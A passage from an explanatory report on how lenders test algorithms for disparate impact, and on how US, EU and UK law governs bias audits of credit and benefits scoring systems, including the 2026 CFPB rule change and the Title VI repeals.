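Black and colleagues contacted more than 100 people who work on fair lending and interviewed 35 of them, from dozens of organisations. The testing programmes they describe begin by giving each model a risk rating. Models that affect customers directly, such as those that approve loans or set prices, get the highest rating and a full disparate impact test, while others get a lighter review.

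The full test often uses the adverse impact ratio or the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If group A averages 640 points, group B averages 620 and the standard deviation is 80, the result is 0.25.

Lenders use such numbers differently. One compared the default rate its model predicted for each racial group with that group's past default rate, and rated the model low-risk if it didn't widen the historical gap between groups. This treats past defaults as enough to justify the gap, although the lender only has default data for people it approved.

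BISG became the standard way to estimate race because lenders were nervous about asking customers directly. The CFPB's 2014 paper on the method gave them a way to run tests that the regulator had signalled it would accept. It also gave lenders a reason not to collect self-reported race, even where the law allows it. Most tests cover only race and sex. One engineer said that firms had little interest in testing for other protected attributes because regulators were satisfied with the existing tests. An aid programme that copied this approach would probably neglect disability, which matters more for benefits than for car loans.

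When a test finds a disparity, most lenders look for an alternative model by removing one variable at a time. A former regulator said that companies generally do no more than this, and several interviewees thought the method no longer works for complex models.

The fair lending team only advises, so an executive can reject a fairer model as too costly and accept the legal risk. Some lenders won't give up any performance. One interviewee knew modellers who treated a change of 0.000001 in a standard accuracy measure as meaningful. Another reasonably asked why lenders let a model's performance slip by 2.5 or 5 percent over time before retraining it, but refuse a similar loss to reduce a disparity.

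### The wall between modellers and testers

Many lenders keep race data away from the people who build their models, to avoid any suspicion of disparate treatment. A separate team holds the data and runs the tests. At some lenders, the builders can't see the results. One engineer described being told to change a model without learning what was wrong with it, which led to rounds of guesswork.

One lender's partial solution is an automatic tool that gives its modellers some information about disparities without showing them anyone's race. The lender limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times might be able to reconstruct the race data.

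Some firms now let the same team build the model and then test it. A benefits office has a stronger reason to keep testing separate from its other work, because a caseworker who can see an estimate of someone's race could use it in a decision. But only individual records need to be kept separate, and the people who build the model can safely see totals for large groups.

### Examinations mattered more than lawsuits

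Bank examiners can inspect a lender's files and practices whether or not anyone has complained. If they find a weakness, they can tell the lender to fix it and start formal enforcement if the lender doesn't. The agency that enforces US employment law, by contrast, relies almost entirely on complaints from workers.

The interviewees said that these examinations drove their work more than private lawsuits did. A lawyer at one institution said the institution worried more about regulators "because we go through fair lending exams all the time". The lawyer added that it searched for alternatives and documented the searches mostly to avoid an unpleasant examination. Someone familiar with the insurance industry, where regular testing was not required, had not seen firms do it voluntarily.

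Examinations also encourage paperwork, such as memos in which lenders describe to examiners a model, its test results and the reasons for rejecting any alternative. One engineer saw a large gap between showing that a lender had searched for a better model and wanting to find one. Another institution often skipped statistical tests for ordinary credit models because it was confident it could justify the models. Supervision made sure that lenders had a procedure, but the procedure didn't always reduce disparities.

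The study shows what people in the industry believe drives their work. It did not measure whether disparities fell or compare similar lenders with and without examinations. It included no small lenders or state regulators, and interviewees may have described their own work too favourably.

Supervision can also weaken quickly when a government changes its priorities. Before the CFPB changed any regulation, it announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases based solely on statistics. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its guidance and postponed upcoming fair lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. The CFPB's survival was in doubt until a federal court ruled that it must remain lawfully funded, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office reports in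 *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026), but funding alone won't make the agency look for disparate impact.

### Who examines an aid programme?

Several public bodies have some of a bank examiner's powers over aid programmes:

| Body | When it acts | What it can inspect | What it can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiner | Routinely, without a complaint | Models, tests and internal files | Corrections, then formal enforcement |
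| Audit office or inspector general | On its own plan or a legislature's request | The agency's records and systems | Usually nothing, but it can publish recommendations |
| US agency that funds the programme | After a complaint or in a compliance review | The recipient's records | Corrections, then loss of funding |
| EU data protection authority | After a complaint or on its own initiative | Personal data and the systems that use it | An end to unlawful processing, and often a fine |
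| Court | When someone sues | What the parties have to disclose | An end to the practice, and sometimes damages |

Audit offices have the access closest to that of examiners. GAO could study the tax agency's confidential selection system, but it could only recommend changes. Michigan's state auditor exposed the false fraud findings only after the unemployment system had made them. Audit offices also look for money agencies have wrongly paid out, and this can push an agency to run more of the checks whose fairness is in doubt.

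Data protection authorities have stronger powers. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the country's tax administration €2.75 million for using childcare benefit applicants' nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways. But these authorities specialise in whether an agency may use certain data, and an agency can produce a large disparity using data it is allowed to use, such as income.

Courts can stop a system altogether, but only if someone knows enough to sue.

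Buying a system from a vendor creates another gap in oversight, because fair lending supervision covers lenders but not the companies that sell them credit scores. An examiner for hospital aid would face the same problem if the hospital had bought a score whose formula only the vendor knew.

### The 2026 credit rule

Since 21 July 2026, the CFPB's Regulation B has stated that ECOA, the credit discrimination statute, does not cover disparate impact. The agency explains why in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). It adopted the proposal unchanged, even though most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed.

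The CFPB's argument starts with the wording of ECOA, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other attributes. When the Supreme Court has found that other laws cover disparate impact, it has stressed phrases about consequences, such as the Fair Housing Act's ban on acts that "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. ECOA has no such phrase. The Federal Reserve Board relied on congressional committee reports when it wrote disparate impact into Regulation B in 1977, but the CFPB considers these reports too weak a basis when the statute's text points the other way. The CFPB also worries that the threat of liability makes lenders take race into account when they set policies.

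The best counter-argument is that the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that another section of the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in mortgages and similar transactions, covers disparate impact even though it doesn't mention consequences either. The CFPB replies that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race. This exemption would be pointless if the law banned only intentional discrimination, so Congress must have assumed that it banned more. The CFPB finds no comparable exemption in ECOA.

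Opponents also cite ECOA's rule on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional, implying that some violations are not. The CFPB answers that the rule may only distinguish degrees of intent. The rule gives neither side much support, because a lender can break ECOA by accident in ways unrelated to disparate impact, such as forgetting to send a refusal notice.

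NCLC doubts that regulators and courts misread ECOA for 50 years, during which Congress amended it several times without removing disparate impact. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that ECOA covers disparate impact and two more have assumed it, but none analysed the text closely. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

The CFPB has a serious argument, but courts don't have to accept it. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so a borrower can still sue under ECOA and argue that the CFPB is wrong. The new rule also keeps the ban on lenders using a neutral factor as a deliberate stand-in for race.

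Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The complaint in the first, the National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), argues that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent legal authority. Two of the other plaintiffs are fair lending compliance firms, according to Public Citizen's *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB*. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law blog, reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime and that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. The blog expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the CFPB.

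The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organisations filed the second lawsuit on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

### Programmes that receive federal money

The more important change for aid concerns Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. It covers state food aid and Medicaid agencies, and most hospitals and colleges.

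The Supreme Court reads Title VI itself as banning only intentional discrimination. The ban on disparate impact came from regulations that federal agencies wrote to implement it. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court ruled that private individuals can't sue to enforce those regulations, so a patient or benefit claimant had to rely on the federal government to act.

In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact enforcement low priority and told the Attorney General to start repealing the Title VI regulations across the government. He also told agencies to re-evaluate ongoing cases, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its own regulations on 10 December 2025, without asking for public comment. It argued that the old rules went beyond the statute and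 pushed organisations to balance outcomes by race.

That repeal applies only to organisations that receive money from the Justice Department. Food aid comes from the Department of Agriculture, Medicaid funding from Health and Human Services, and most federal student aid from the Department of Education, and each department has its own Title VI regulations. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) made the same change, effective 11 June 2026. Where a department's regulations still ban disparate impact, the President's order makes enforcement unlikely.

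The repeal removed a power that the government had rarely used. The Department of Justice describes its enforcement since 2001 as "minimal and sporadic". It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, including those about intentional discrimination, although it made about 5,900 awards in 2023 alone. A later government would have to restore the regulations before it could use them.

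The Justice Department kept a provision in its regulations that recipients should have racial and ethnic data on the people who benefit from their programmes. It also accepts that unequal outcomes can help prove intentional discrimination. So a recipient can still have good reason to measure a disparity, even if the department won't treat the disparity itself as a violation.

### What housing and state law still cover

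People can still sue for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. The Act covers mortgages, home equity loans and home improvement loans, but not ordinary car loans or credit cards. It also gives some protection to people seeking housing assistance. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its own disparate impact regulation, but repeal would not overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling that allows these suits.

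State law fills some of the gaps. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong credit discrimination laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may still be illegal there, and Maryland added protection against it to its housing law in May 2026. National lenders therefore still have reasons to test for disparate impact, and some asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating race to do so.

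For aid, it matters whether a state's law covers public agencies, hospitals and colleges as well as lenders. New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025. They cover lending, housing and places of public accommodation, which under New Jersey law include hospitals and colleges. A New Jersey hospital that uses a charity care score therefore has a legal reason to compare results by race.

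Illinois has come closest to replacing the protection Title VI no longer provides. Its Civil Rights Act of 2003 forbids state and local governments from using methods of administration that have a discriminatory effect by race, colour, national origin or gender. It also lets the people affected, including benefits claimants, sue over such effects, which *Sandoval* prevents them from doing under the federal regulations.

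### European law

The EU's Racial Equality Directive, adopted in 2000, forbids indirect discrimination based on race or ethnic origin in employment, social security, healthcare and education. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the institution has to prove that it did not discriminate. National courts can accept statistics as evidence. EU protection against discrimination based on disability, religion or age is mostly limited to employment, so a disabled person claiming benefits may have to rely on national law.

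Getting the statistics is harder, because the General Data Protection Regulation allows ethnic data to be processed only under certain exceptions. One is explicit consent, but consent to a benefits office is often invalid because people who need its money can't freely refuse. Another allows processing for a substantial public interest if EU or national law provides for it. In 2022 the EU's highest court ruled that information which indirectly reveals sensitive facts gets the same protection, so a European version of BISG, which estimates ethnicity partly from surnames, would probably need an exception too.

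The AI Act's exception for using sensitive data to detect and correct bias is limited to high-risk systems. As adopted in 2024, it applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The organisation must limit and record access to the sensitive data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. This version covers providers, meaning organisations that develop a system or have one developed under their own name, but not an agency that only uses a system it bought. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use these systems, so such an agency needs to check the amended wording before relying on it.

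The EU AI Act lists AI systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits and services. Providers of these systems must examine their data for bias, and public bodies must assess the systems' effect on fundamental rights before first using them. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027. Under the Act as adopted, systems that public authorities already use have until August 2030 to comply.

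These duties may not cover some of the systems that have caused the most trouble. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to include rules written entirely by people, so the points table that the Dutch student finance agency used would probably be exempt. It is also unclear whether the high-risk list covers a score that only selects claims for a check. Discrimination law applies in both cases, but nobody would have to test the system in advance.

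British law is more favourable to testing. It expressly allows organisations to process data on ethnicity to monitor equality, under certain safeguards, so the main obstacle for the Department for Work and Pensions is that too few claimants answer its questions. Public bodies must also have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The same duty applies to benefits agencies, so it is hard for them to defend never having checked their algorithms for bias.

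### Should an agency hold data on ethnicity?

One argument against collecting data on protected attributes is that such data has been misused before. During the Second World War, German occupiers used Dutch population registers, which recorded religion, to find and deport Jews. Data that an agency collects for a fairness test could also leak, or a later government could use it for another purpose. People who depend on benefits cannot easily refuse to provide it, and some may not apply if they fear what the agency will do with their answer.

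Leaving ethnicity out of the records didn't protect Dutch students from discrimination, and it made the discrimination harder to prove. Meanwhile, the student finance agency could truthfully say that its score didn't use ethnicity.

When the Dutch government eventually measured the problem, the agency received only rounded totals from Statistics Netherlands, which answers much of the privacy objection. The historical warning also applies fully to a statistics office's register, but a country that already keeps one adds little risk by using it for an audit. The case for creating a new list inside a benefits office is much weaker, and an agency should consider it only if linkage and a voluntary sample have both failed.

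### How a test can create legal risk

A lawyer told Black and colleagues that testing a model when the law doesn't require it could expose a company to additional risk. The most obvious risk is that the results become evidence in a lawsuit. For example, if a hospital finds that its score misses eligible Black patients twice as often as eligible white patients and keeps using it, a patient who sues may be able to obtain the audit results.

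Congress tried to reduce this risk for lenders in 1996 by protecting the results of some self-tests. The protection applies only if the lender acts on any likely violation it finds, and only to tests that produce new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers. It does not cover statistical analyses of existing loan files, including BISG audits. It also doesn't cover benefits agencies or hospital charity care.

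Changing an algorithm in response to an audit carries a different risk, because someone may call a change made after comparing racial groups disparate treatment. The Department of Justice now argues that disparate impact rules pushed organisations into disparate treatment. Measuring a gap is safer than adjusting for it because measurement changes nobody's result. Knowing about a gap is also different from intending it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court ruled that intentional discrimination means choosing a policy at least partly because of its harm to a group, not merely in spite of it.

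The US changes give institutions more reason not to audit. When regulators enforced disparate impact, an institution could be liable for a gap it had not discovered. If only intentional discrimination is illegal, an institution that never measures its outcomes avoids creating evidence against itself. Not measuring is still risky where state law, housing law or the British equality duty applies.

Skipping an audit can also be expensive. If the Dutch student finance agency had compared outcomes in the first few years of its checks, the government would have far fewer students to compensate.
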